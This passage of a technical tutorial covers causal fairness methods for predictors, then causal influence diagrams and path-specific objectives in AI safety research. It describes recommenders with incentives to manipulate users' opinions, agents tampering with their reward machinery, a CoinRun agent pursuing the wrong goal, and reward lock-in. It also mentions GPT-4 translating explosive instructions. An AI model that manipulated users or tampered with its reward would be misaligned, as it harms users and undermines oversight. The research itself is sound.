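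One graph implies that race has no causal effect on the score, and the other that it doubles the odds. The first graph also implies that race has no influence on how many prior offences the authorities record, which is a strong conclusion to draw from correlations among a few binary variables. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair, because an algorithm can use something like a ZIP code against Black defendants, so they do not think their result clears COMPAS.

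### Fitting a fairer distribution

To remove an unfair effect, Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world" that resembles the real one as closely as possible. If $p$ is the distribution of the data, they choose

$$p^* = \arg\min_q \ D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_l \le PSE(q) \le \epsilon_u$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how poorly $q$ describes data drawn from $p$. $PSE(q)$ is the unfair path-specific effect under $q$, and the two limits are the smallest and largest values of it that the analyst will tolerate. With a finite sample, this amounts to fitting a model by maximum likelihood while rejecting any parameters that put the effect outside these limits.

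A new applicant comes from the real world, so the unfair influence has already affected their characteristics. Nabi and Shpitser therefore predict only from variables whose distribution is the same in the real and fair worlds, such as age, and average over the rest using $p^*$. They consider some loss of information unavoidable, because the predictions that made the best use of all the information were discriminatory.

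The loss can be severe. In the hiring example with degrees, the usual version of the method would average over the degree, so every woman would receive the same prediction whether or not she has a degree. A woman with a degree would receive a lower prediction because few other women have one.

They tried the method on two datasets, requiring the unfair effect to have an odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. In the Broward County data, the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending had an odds ratio of 1.3, and removing it lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. In the other dataset, which records whether people earn more than \$50,000 a year, they counted the direct effect of sex and its effects through marital status as unfair, with a combined odds ratio of 3.16. Removing these effects lowered accuracy from 82 to 72 percent. Deleting sex from the model did not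 lower accuracy, but it left the path through marital status in place.

Accuracy will probably fall somewhat, because these tests compare predictions with outcomes from the unfair world. If employers underpay women, a model that ignores the underpayment will predict women's actual incomes less accurately.

A more serious risk is that the fitted model satisfies the constraint while the actual effect remains. In one simulation where the true direct effect was about 3, Nabi and Shpitser fitted a deliberately wrong model of the outcome and constrained the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. The effect was within that range according to the model, but it was 3.07 when they measured it again with an estimator that doesn't depend on the outcome model.

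When the unfair effect is not identifiable, Zhang, Wu and Wu proposed removing paths from the model until it is. Nabi and Shpitser object that this redefines success, because the paths still exist in the world. They suggest constraining the effect along a larger, identifiable set of paths that includes the unfair ones. This limits the unfair effect only if the effects along all the paths in the set have the same sign, since otherwise a large effect along one path could be cancelled by an opposite effect along another.

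### Correcting the individual case

Chiappa and Gillam keep the information that averaging discards by correcting each person's data and leaving the model unchanged. They make the correction with Pearl's three-step method for counterfactuals, but change the sensitive attribute only along the unfair arrows.

Here is an invented example with the same structure as theirs. A firm rates applicants on the level of their school mathematics course, $M$, and a test score, $L$, with $A=1$ for a woman:

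$$M = 3 - A + \varepsilon_M, \qquad L = 2M - A + \varepsilon_L, \qquad Y = M + L - 2A$$

Schools placed girls one level too low, and the firm takes two points off women's ratings. The analyst considers both unfair, but accepts the arrow from sex to the test score, perhaps because it reflects different interests. Suppose a woman took a level 3 course and scored 7 on the test, which gives her a rating of 8. The correction goes as follows:

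1. Work out her noise terms from her data. They are $\varepsilon_M = 1$ and $\varepsilon_L = 2$.
2. Recompute her course level as if she were a man, keeping her noise. It becomes 4.
3. Recompute her test score from the corrected course level, but leave $A=1$ in that equation, because the arrow is fair. The score becomes 9.
4. Recompute her rating from the corrected values, without the two-point penalty. It becomes 13.

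Of the five points she gains, two come from the penalty, one from the course level itself and two from the effect of the course on her test score. Her own ability, which is in the noise terms, still affects her rating. Nabi and Shpitser's method would average over both the course and the test, so all women would get the same rating.

If sex affects course levels in some way that the equations omit, that part of the effect ends up in the noise terms, and the correction does not remove it. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replace the noise with a latent variable, which a neural network infers from each person's data, and penalise the network during training if that variable is distributed differently for men and women.

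On the income data, Chiappa and Gillam's corrected predictions were 80.2 percent accurate after 8,000 training steps and 79.4 percent after 15,000. After 20,000, accuracy fell to 74.0 percent, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier. By that standard, Nabi and Shpitser's 72 percent was no better than ignoring the applicants' data. But it is hard to tell how fair the more accurate predictions are, because Chiappa and Gillam report how similar the latent variables are for the two sexes and not how much of the unfair effect remains.

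In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) improved the constrained approach. They rewrote the regression so that the unfair effect appears as a single coefficient, which ordinary software can set to zero. They also predicted new cases in batches, treating the unknown outcomes as missing data, so that the model can use all the available information about each person. In a simulation with a direct effect of 2.19, the original method raised the mean squared error from 1.00 to 3.50, while the best new variant raised it only to 1.17.

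Part of that gain may come from the best variant's ability to meet the constraint by changing the weight given to people of different backgrounds as well as the prediction rule. An effect that averages zero over the reweighted population might not average zero over the people who actually apply.

### The smallest change that removes the effect

In 2024, Nabi and David Benkeser asked which predictor has the lowest error among all those with no unfair effect. For squared error, the answer is a formula. If $f$ is the best unconstrained predictor, there is a weight function $D$, determined by how common each combination of characteristics is, for which the average of $f \times D$ equals the unfair effect. The best fair predictor is then

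$$f^* = f - \frac{E[fD]}{E[D^2]}\, D$$

At the hiring firm, the unfair effect is the direct effect of −0.20. If half of the applicants are women, the formula changes the predicted hiring rates as follows:

| | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.20 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.51 |
| Woman | 0.10 → 0.16 | 0.30 → 0.47 |

The predictions for women with degrees change most. These women are only an eighth of the applicants, so changing their predictions adds little to the total error. But their predictions get half of the weight in the direct effect, because half of the men have degrees.

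The new direct effect is zero only on average. The prediction for a woman with a degree is still about 4 points lower than for a man with a degree, while the prediction for a woman without one is 4 points higher than for a man without one. These differences cancel out because the constraint applies only to the average effect. Someone who holds that discrimination law protects individuals rather than groups would have to constrain the effect separately for people with and without degrees, which would raise the error further.

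### Policies that everyone would reject

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that causal criteria make poor rules for decisions. In their main example, a college with a limited number of places sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect preparation and scores. Everyone with a stake in the outcome values admitting an applicant according to the applicant's chance of graduating, plus a diversity bonus $\lambda \ge 0$ if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. People may disagree about the size of $\lambda$.

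"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences" proves that an admissions policy satisfying counterfactual or path-specific fairness is almost always strongly Pareto dominated, which means that everyone with a stake in admissions would prefer the same alternative policy. The theorem assumes that these people agree on how applicants rank within each racial group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. It also assumes that the value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly, without many exact ties. "Almost always" has a precise mathematical meaning here, which is that exceptions exist but are negligible among all possible populations.

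Policies that are not dominated admit the best applicants in each group down to some cutoff, which can differ between groups. A causal criterion requires certain averages of admission rates to match between the actual and the counterfactual applicants, and a policy with cutoffs will meet this requirement only by coincidence.

Counterfactual fairness has a starker consequence. The college must admit everyone with the same probability if an applicant with any given score could have had any other score had their race been different. To see why, suppose there are finitely many scores, and take the applicant with the highest chance of admission in either group. Fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group has the same maximal chance.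 Applying the same argument to an applicant in that group shows that everyone in the first group has this chance too.

For example, suppose that 800 applicants from a majority and 200 from a minority compete for 500 places. In each group, half have high scores and a 90 percent chance of graduating, and half have low scores and a 50 percent chance. On average, a lottery admits 100 minority students and produces 350 graduates. If the college instead admits 380 majority students with high scores, all 100 minority students with high scores and 20 with low ones, it gets 120 minority students and an average of 442 graduates. Everyone will prefer the second policy, whatever value of $\lambda$ they hold.

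The lottery result depends heavily on uncertainty about the counterfactual score. If race lowered every minority applicant's score by exactly 10 points, the college could add the 10 points back and select on the corrected scores, which would be counterfactually fair. The car insurer in the example from Kusner and colleagues could make this kind of correction because it knew exactly how much redness to subtract. The college could also select on any characteristic that race does not affect, if it could observe one.

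Defenders of causal criteria have other answers. The theorem compares policies by the number of graduates and the make-up of the class, and someone who thinks it wrong to reject a person because of their race will not accept that better totals make up for it. The preferred policy in the example rejects 20 majority applicants with high scores and admits 20 minority applicants with low ones, and a 2023 Supreme Court ruling bars US colleges from using race in this way. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is, and it could be small in a particular case. Nor is the theorem an objection to auditing, since an auditor can measure an effect along a path without requiring it to be zero. Still, Nilforoshan and colleagues give a good reason not to impose a causal criterion without first working out whom the resulting policy would admit.

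### From predictions to decisions

In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2019), Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser extended the fair-world method from predictions to decisions, which change what happens next. In historical data, unfair influences can affect both past decisions and the outcomes used to judge them. For example, if police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, a policy chosen to minimise recorded rearrests will tend to detain more people from that group, even if they reoffend no more often than others. The method constrains the unfair effects on both decisions and outcomes, then picks the policy with the best expected outcome in the resulting fair world. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser proved that applying this policy to new cases produces a distribution that satisfies the constraints, and illustrated the method with simulated and criminal justice data.

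Nabi and Shpitser also suggest representing affirmative action as a lower limit on the effect of race on admission along "valid paths". These paths might run through academic merit or extracurricular activities, or might include the direct path. As before, of the distributions that meet the limit, they would choose the one closest to the real distribution.

In 2018, Nabi, Phyllis Kanki and Shpitser studied a different task, maximising an effect along a path. They used data from a treatment programme in Nigeria to study how to choose treatments for HIV patients. A drug acts chemically on the virus, but it also affects how reliably patients take it, for example through its side effects. They looked for the rule, based on each patient's characteristics, that maximises the chemical effect while adherence stays at the level it would have under a reference treatment. This rule maximises a natural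 direct effect, which excludes the path through adherence.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a constraint. Suppose a drug's chance of suppressing the virus is its chemical strength multiplied by the share of doses that patients take. The old drug has a strength of 0.6 and patients take 90 percent of the doses, so it works for 54 percent of them. The new drug has a strength of 0.8, but because of its unpleasant side effects patients take only half of the doses, so it works for 40 percent. If patients took the new drug as reliably as the old one, it would work for 72 percent.

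With the old drug as the reference, the new one has a direct effect of +18 points, so a doctor who maximises the direct effect will prescribe it. That is the right choice if a nurse can supervise every dose. Otherwise, the share of patients with the virus suppressed will be 14 points lower than with the old drug, because the objective ignores missed doses but does not prevent them. If the doctor were instead constrained to drugs for which poor adherence lowers suppression by, say, no more than 10 points, the new drug would be ruled out, because the missed doses would lower suppression by 24 points at the old drug's strength.

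## When an agent has an incentive to control a variable

A doctor who maximises a drug's direct effect ignores missed doses. Similarly, a designer might want a recommender to ignore its effect on users' opinions. That would make a difference only if changing those opinions can affect how many clicks the recommender gets. AI safety researchers study such cases with causal influence diagrams, causal graphs that mark some variables as an agent's decisions and others as its utility.

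Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make choices. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used them to work out what an agent with a given objective would benefit from observing or influencing. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw an influence diagram before they act and revise it as they go. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses these diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

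### The recommender as a diagram

The full recommender diagram in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues adds two variables to the triangle of posts (the decision), opinions and clicks (the utility). One is the user's original opinions, which help determine their later opinions. The other is a model of those original opinions, which the recommender uses to choose posts. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent has the variable's value when it decides.

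A structural causal influence model adds a function for every variable except the decision. The agent supplies the missing function with a policy, a possibly random rule for choosing posts based on the information it has. Fixing the policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions, nested counterfactuals and path-specific effects work as before, with the agent's decision as the cause and its utility as the outcome. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

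### The instrumental control incentive

According to the 2019 paper, an agent has an incentive to intervene on any variable it would benefit from setting freely. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. Similarly, a recommender might benefit from choosing its users' original opinions, but no post can change those.

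The instrumental control incentive therefore counts only influence that the agent's decision can have. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ another variable and $\mathcal{U}$ the total utility. The nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while the decision itself stayed as the policy chose it. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

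$$E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid pa^D]$$

where $pa^D$ is the information the agent has when it decides. The difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect. Its reference value is the optimal decision, and the alternative $d$ affects utility only through $X$.

The table gives the clicks per 100 posts for each of three invented users whose opinions start out moderate. Political posts make their opinions strong, and neutral posts leave them moderate.

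| | Neutral posts, moderate opinions | Neutral posts, strong opinions | Political posts, moderate opinions | Political posts, strong opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Cara | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

In practice, the recommender can get either 30 clicks with neutral posts or 50 with political ones. The optimal policy therefore shows political posts to all three users, who end up with strong opinions. To test whether the recommender has an incentive to control users' opinions, we keep the political posts but give each user the opinions they would have had after neutral posts.

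Ana's clicks would then fall from 50 to 25, so the recommender has an incentive to control her opinions. Ben's would rise from 50 to 60. The recommender loses clicks by changing his opinions, but this also counts as an incentive because the definition requires only a difference in clicks. Cara's clicks would stay at 50, so the recommender has no incentive to control her opinions, even though it changes them as much as Ana's. It merely influences them, which can still do harm.

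### Reading the incentive off the diagram

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility variable. In the recommender diagram, such paths run through the user's influenced opinions and the clicks, but not through the user's original opinions.

If no path leads from the decision to $X$, the decision cannot change $X$, and if no path leads from $X$ to utility, $X$ cannot change utility. In either case $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ equals $\mathcal{U}$, so there is no incentive. Conversely, for any diagram with a path from the decision through $X$ to utility, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ took the value it would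 have had under decision 0, the utility would be 0, so this model has the incentive.

"Admits" thus means that at least one model with this diagram has the incentive. Ana, Ben and Cara share a diagram, but the incentive is missing for Cara. The test can rule out an incentive for every model with a given diagram, but it cannot show that a particular model has one. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that nobody has yet established how often the incentive is present when the diagram allows it, and that the diagram does not show how strong it is. Cara's case suggests that strength is what matters in practice. If she clicked on 49 political posts instead of 50 when her opinions were moderate, there would be an incentive on her opinions, but it would be worth only one click.

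The test relies on a correct diagram, and data on the agent's behaviour may not reveal a mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues give two models in which the decision $D$ is 0 or 1 and $W$ copies it. The utility is $W + D$ in one and $2D$ in the other. Every policy produces the same data in both, but the agent has an incentive to control $W$ only in the model with $W + D$. A platform could face this problem if its users' opinions closely followed what it showed them. Unlike fairness researchers, designers choose the objective and so know which variables enter it, but they still have to find out how posts affect opinions and how opinions affect clicks.

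Carey and colleagues also warn that ruling out an incentive to control one variable offers little assurance if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose a recommender has no incentive to control users' opinions but does have an incentive to control how angry they are. If angrier users tend to hold stronger opinions, it may choose the same posts it would have chosen with an incentive to control opinions.

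### Response incentives and the grade predictor

The same framework covers the influence of other variables on the agent's decision. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if some intervention on $X$ would change the decision in at least one case. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to it. Such an incentive can be desirable, for example if $X$ is an instruction to shut down, but not if $X$ is race.

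Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. The predictor takes each applicant's gender and high school as inputs, and its utility is its accuracy. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these.

To test for a response incentive, we delete the arrows into the decision that carry no useful information, then look for a directed path from $X$ to the decision. Given the school, gender doesn't help predict the grade, so we delete the arrow from gender. The path from race through school to the predicted grade remains. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

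Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when there is a response incentive on the sensitive attribute. In the university's case, a predictor could be unfair with respect to gender, since it has gender as an input, but this would not make its predictions more accurate. The objective can, however, reward unfairness with respect to race. Suppose students from one school average 70 and students from another average 60. An accurate predictor has to predict different grades for the two groups. A student at the weaker school who would have gone to the better one had her race been different then gets a prediction 10 points lower because of her race, even though race is not an input to the predictor.

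Given an applicant's school, race adds no information about the grade, so using race as an input would not improve the prediction. A test for such an improvement would therefore miss the problem.

The proposed remedy is to withhold the school from the predictor. In this small diagram, the predictor then has only gender, which is uninformative, so it can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone. Similarly, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness only by lottery. Someone who regards the path through school as fair would not want this remedy and would need a path-specific version of the test. Carey credits Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues with establishing one in 2022.

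Both uses concern influence along particular causal paths. In fairness research the unwanted paths lead from the sensitive attribute to the decision, whereas with control incentives the decision is the cause and the unwanted paths lead from it to utility. The university can therefore change the predictor's inputs, while the recommender's designer can change which effects count towards the system's objective, as path-specific objectives do.

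### Incentive and intention

An incentive on users' opinions doesn't imply that the recommender shows political posts in order to change them. In Ben's case, it shows them despite the effect on his opinions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that captures the difference. Roughly, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends its effect on $X$ if guaranteeing that effect would make some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ at least as good:

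$$E_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \le E_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{X_\pi}]$$

If several effects are needed to make the alternative as good, the agent intends all of them, provided none is superfluous. The full definition also applies the guarantee only in the circumstances where it is needed, so an agent doesn't intend what would have happened anyway.

If Ana's opinions were certain to become strong, neutral posts would get 50 clicks from her, as many as political ones, so the recommender intends to change her opinions. If Ben's and Cara's opinions were certain to become strong, neutral posts would still get only 30 clicks from Ben and 40 from Cara, so the recommender doesn't intend to change theirs.

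Carey proposes a second kind of intention, which is present if the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative if it had no effect on $X$. Ana's case also passes this test, because political posts would get only 25 clicks if her opinions stayed moderate, fewer than the 30 for neutral posts. But the two tests can give different results. Suppose that, with strong opinions, Ana would click on only 20 neutral posts. Neutral posts would then do worse than political posts even if her opinions were guaranteed to become strong, so the change in her opinions is unintended by Ward and colleagues' definition. It is still intended by Carey's test, which seems right, since political posts are worth showing to her only because they change her opinions.

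The same graphical test applies to both kinds of intention and to the control incentive. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. A path from the fire to Bob's utility runs through the insurance payment, but none runs through the car, so he has neither an incentive nor an intention to destroy it. However, the incentive depends on the environment and its optimal policies, while intention depends on the agent's beliefs and the policy it actually follows.

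Since an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. This test matches the other definition if the agent would act optimally under every such change and switches policies only for a strict gain. Language models may not meet those conditions. GPT-4, a 2023 model, translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The added sentence may instead have alerted it that the text was instructions for making an explosive.

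### Agents that are not optimal

To predict behaviour from any of these incentives, we have to assume that the agent is optimal for its stated objective, or at least, as Carey and colleagues put it, "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. A weak recommender might never discover that political posts get more clicks from Ana. A trained system may also pursue something other than its stated objective. Ward and colleagues discuss agents that other researchers trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level. An incentive analysis based on the stated objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

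Even for optimal agents, the absence of an incentive can be a weak guarantee, because an incentive exists only if the inequality holds for every optimal policy. Suppose neutral posts would get 50 clicks from Ana whatever her opinions, and political posts would also get 50, but only by changing her opinions. Showing either kind of post would then be optimal. Because showing neutral posts gains nothing through her opinions, the recommender would have no incentive to control her opinions, but it might still show her political posts and change them. A diagram with no path through opinions gives a stronger guarantee, because the proof then holds for every policy, optimal or not.

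The result can also depend on which part of a system we call the agent. Carey considers a Q-learner, a program that estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent and reward is its utility, a path runs from its action through the next state of the world to its utility, so the diagram admits an incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action. The diagram then admits no incentive on the next state, although the program's behavior has not changed.

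*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that causal influence diagrams model a single agent in an otherwise random environment, while real systems deal with people and other AI systems. Multi-agent versions exist, but Carey leaves the analysis of incentives in them to future work. He notes that if another player observes an agent's policy and responds strategically, the agent may have incentives that the single-agent test rules out. For example, people who write posts for a living may change what they write to suit the recommender. The recommender's policy then affects which posts are available to it, and the recommender diagram omits this path.

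## Objectives that leave out chosen causal paths

The operator of a platform may want a recommender that gains nothing by changing users' opinions, even though posts can change them. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed training an agent on a path-specific objective, so that it maximises the effect of its actions on its utility along permitted causal paths only. The effect is measured relative to a default action that the designer chooses.

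### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues intend the proposal for parts of the environment they call delicate. A delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a reward may be hard to write.

The possible values of the delicate state may have no ethical ranking, or writing one down may be wrong. For example, few people would want a platform to award points for its users' political views. Even where a ranking exists, we may not trust the designers to describe it. A reward may also be impossible to enforce. If the delicate state is the machinery that computes the agent's reward, an agent that tampers with it can remove the penalty for tampering. Designers could easily reward a trading program for raising the price of a share, but deliberately moving the price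 may be illegal market manipulation.

Finally, designers may withhold a reward to keep roles separate. If one system uses a rating of another's performance, the rated system should do its job and not try to influence the rating. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

An agent can have an incentive to control the delicate state even when its reward leaves that state out. The recommender was rewarded only for clicks, but it had an incentive to control Ana's opinions because they affected her clicks. Penalising every change of opinion would instead give the recommender a reason to stop people from changing their minds. Farquhar and colleagues want an agent that tries neither to change the delicate state nor to keep it fixed. This is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed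 at it are unlikely to harm it.

### The definition and the proof

Farquhar and colleagues divide time into steps. Each step $t$ has an action $A_t$, a reward $R_t$, a delicate state $Z_t$ and a robust state $S_t$, which contains everything else. On a platform, $Z_t$ could be users' opinions and $S_t$ could include how many people are active and which groups they belong to. An action can affect both states at the next step, and each state can affect the other. The utility $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the rewards.

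The agent makes many decisions, but a path-specific effect has a single cause. Farquhar and colleagues therefore score one decision at a time and assume that a policy $\pi$, the one the agent currently expects to follow, will make the later ones. Let $a$ be the action under consideration and $\bar a$ the default action. The permitted arrows, $G'$, are all the arrows in the graph except those that lead from actions or from the robust state into the delicate state, from the present step onwards. For one setting $\epsilon$ of the noise terms, the path-specific objective is

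$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = PSE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\ \mathcal{U}, \epsilon)$$

The right-hand side is Pearl's path-specific effect on utility when the action changes from $\bar a$ to $a$, in a model where all later decisions follow $\pi$.

Removing only the arrows from actions to the delicate state would still let actions affect it through the robust state. For example, a recommender could steer people into a discussion group, which is part of the robust state, and the group could then change their opinions. The arrows from the delicate state to the robust state and the rewards remain, so the recommender can still show cookery posts to people who like cooking.

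Farquhar and colleagues prove that the objective has a simpler form:

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}(\epsilon) - \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar a}(\epsilon)$$

The first term is the utility if the agent takes action $a$ but the delicate state follows the course it would have followed under the default action. The proof applies Pearl's procedure for path-specific effects to this graph:

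1. Every arrow into the delicate state from an action or from the robust state transmits the reference value. The only other arrows into it come from its own earlier values, and the earliest of these predates the decision. The delicate state therefore follows its course under $\bar a$, written $Z_{\bar a}$.
2. All other arrows transmit new values. The rewards are therefore those the agent would get from action $a$ if the delicate state followed $Z_{\bar a}$.
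3. The procedure then subtracts the utility under $\bar a$. This amount is the same whichever action the agent is considering, so it does not affect which action scores best.
4. An agent that maximises this objective is maximising ordinary utility in a model where no path leads from its action to the delicate state. By the graphical test, it has no instrumental control incentive on that state.

Ana, Ben and Cara develop strong opinions if they see political posts. With neutral posts as the default, the calculation treats their opinions as moderate whatever the recommender shows them. Neutral posts then score 30 for Ana and political posts 25, so the recommender shows her neutral posts and her opinions don't change. But political posts score 60 for Ben and 50 for Cara, against 30 for neutral posts, so the recommender shows them political posts and their opinions still become strong. The objective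 also overstates Ben's clicks, predicting 60 when the platform gets 50.

### Cats and pandas

In a comment on *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), the researcher Koen Holtman gives the example of a recommender that chooses five posts in advance and offers them one after another. At each link, the user either clicks or leaves the site. She clicks on any cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it changes her opinion of pandas, and she then clicks on every further panda post.

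For five cat posts, the expected number of clicks is

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

For five panda posts, there is a 0.4 chance that she clicks on the first and therefore on all five, so the expected number is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. If we hold her opinion of pandas at its original value, each click has a probability of 0.4 and the expected number falls to

$$0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66$$

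A recommender that maximises actual clicks will show pandas. One that maximises clicks with her opinion held fixed will show cats, because a cat post is then more attractive than a panda post at every position. Relative to a default of cats, switching to pandas has a total effect of +1.03 clicks but an effect of −0.31 along the paths that leave out her opinion.

The platform gives up about half of its clicks. Holtman describes this as a type of myopia, in which the recommender invests less in changing the user's opinion than it would need to get the most clicks. But the myopia is selective. If a cat post led the user to subscribe to the site, the recommender would still get credit for the clicks that followed, provided the designer had put subscriptions in the robust state.

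The objective also does not distinguish harmful influence from helpful influence. Coming to like pandas is harmless, and the same numbers could apply to a language course whose first lesson people dislike and whose later lessons they enjoy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that beneficial influence may be the main value of some AI systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots. A tutor that got no credit for results it achieved by changing its students' interests would miss much of what good teachers do.

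### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

The calculation requires the values the delicate state would take over time under the default action, which nobody observes if the agent does something else. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to supply these values.

| Method | Delicate state in the calculation | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The course it would take if a trusted policy chose the actions | A simulation of the whole system |
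| State baseline | A course given by a rule for how the state changes | Knowledge of how it tends to develop |
| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | A record of that value, and little change over time |

Suppose a news recommender is planning its posts for the last month of an election campaign. With a fixed state, it would choose posts for the final week as though voters still held today's opinions. With a state baseline, the designer could use polls from earlier campaigns to predict how undecided voters usually make up their minds. With a policy baseline, the designer would simulate what each user would think by the final week if they had been shown, say, a chronological feed. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as heuristics.

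Even the fixed state can be hard to supply. Holtman doubts that a platform could build an accurate model of one person's original opinions from their past clicks alone. It could pool data from many users, but then it would be hard to separate the opinions people arrived with from those they formed after seeing its posts. Carey and colleagues suggested learning from users who had each seen only one post. Holtman agrees this could work but expects it to leave so little training data that recommendations might get much worse.

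Whatever the method, the values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the score for a month of posts used opinions from a survey taken halfway through that month, the earlier posts could change the survey's results, and the agent would again have an incentive to influence opinions. If the designer filled in the opinions that the agent's own posts produce, the objective would be the ordinary one. Farquhar and colleagues add that the values must not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, or the usual guarantees that training will converge no longer apply.

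### What the default action commits a designer to

The proof holds for any default action, including a bad one, and the designer's choice of default determines which changes of opinion the agent's calculation assumes. Suppose that a platform's old recommender shows panda posts and the designer adopts it as the default. The calculation now includes the change of opinion that panda posts cause. Five panda posts score 2.0 and five cat posts score 0.97, so the new recommender shows pandas and changes the user's opinion exactly as the old one did. It still has no control incentive on her opinion, because its own choice does not affect the opinion used in the calculation.

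*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses random recommendations to define "natural preference shifts", as an approximation to having no recommender. But random recommendations are not neutral, because random posts influence people too. In the paper's running example, preferences under the random recommender drifted towards the opposite pole from the one the trained recommenders pushed them to. Random recommendations also differ from having no recommender because people would then get their news from friends and newspapers, whose choices are not random.

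The default also determines whose judgement counts when people's preferences decide how good an action is. Carroll and colleagues compare several objectives for this situation. One of them, which they match to the formula of Farquhar and colleagues, is

$$\max_\pi\ E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{noop})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is a person's state of mind, $R_\theta$ is the value a person in that state puts on what happens, and $\pi_{noop}$ is a policy of doing nothing. Each of the agent's actions therefore counts for what the person would have thought it worth at that time if the agent had never acted. Holding $\theta$ fixed means judging every action by the person's initial state of mind.

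A recommender can behave differently depending on whether its objective uses the user's recorded preferences or the preferences he would have if the AI did nothing. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob normally values being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but at +100 once he believes in them. He stops believing if the AI does nothing for one step. If the designer records Bob's preferences while he is a believer, a recommender that keeps those preferences fixed will go on showing him conspiracy theories, and will draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If the objective instead uses the preferences Bob would have under inaction, each conspiracy theory after the first step counts as −100, so the recommender stops showing them.

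Periodically updating the fixed preferences would let the recommender adapt if Bob lost interest for some other reason. But Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not be enough, because someone in Bob's position may again say that he wants to stay as he is.

Judging actions by the wishes a person would have if the assistant did nothing does not help Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If nobody encourages him, he never tries and keeps the ambition. Under either objective, an AI assistant will judge its actions by that ambition and urge him to become a poet. Once he becomes one, he dislikes it and values each further step at −10. The assistant will keep encouraging him anyway, because it counts only the wishes he would have had if he had never written poetry.

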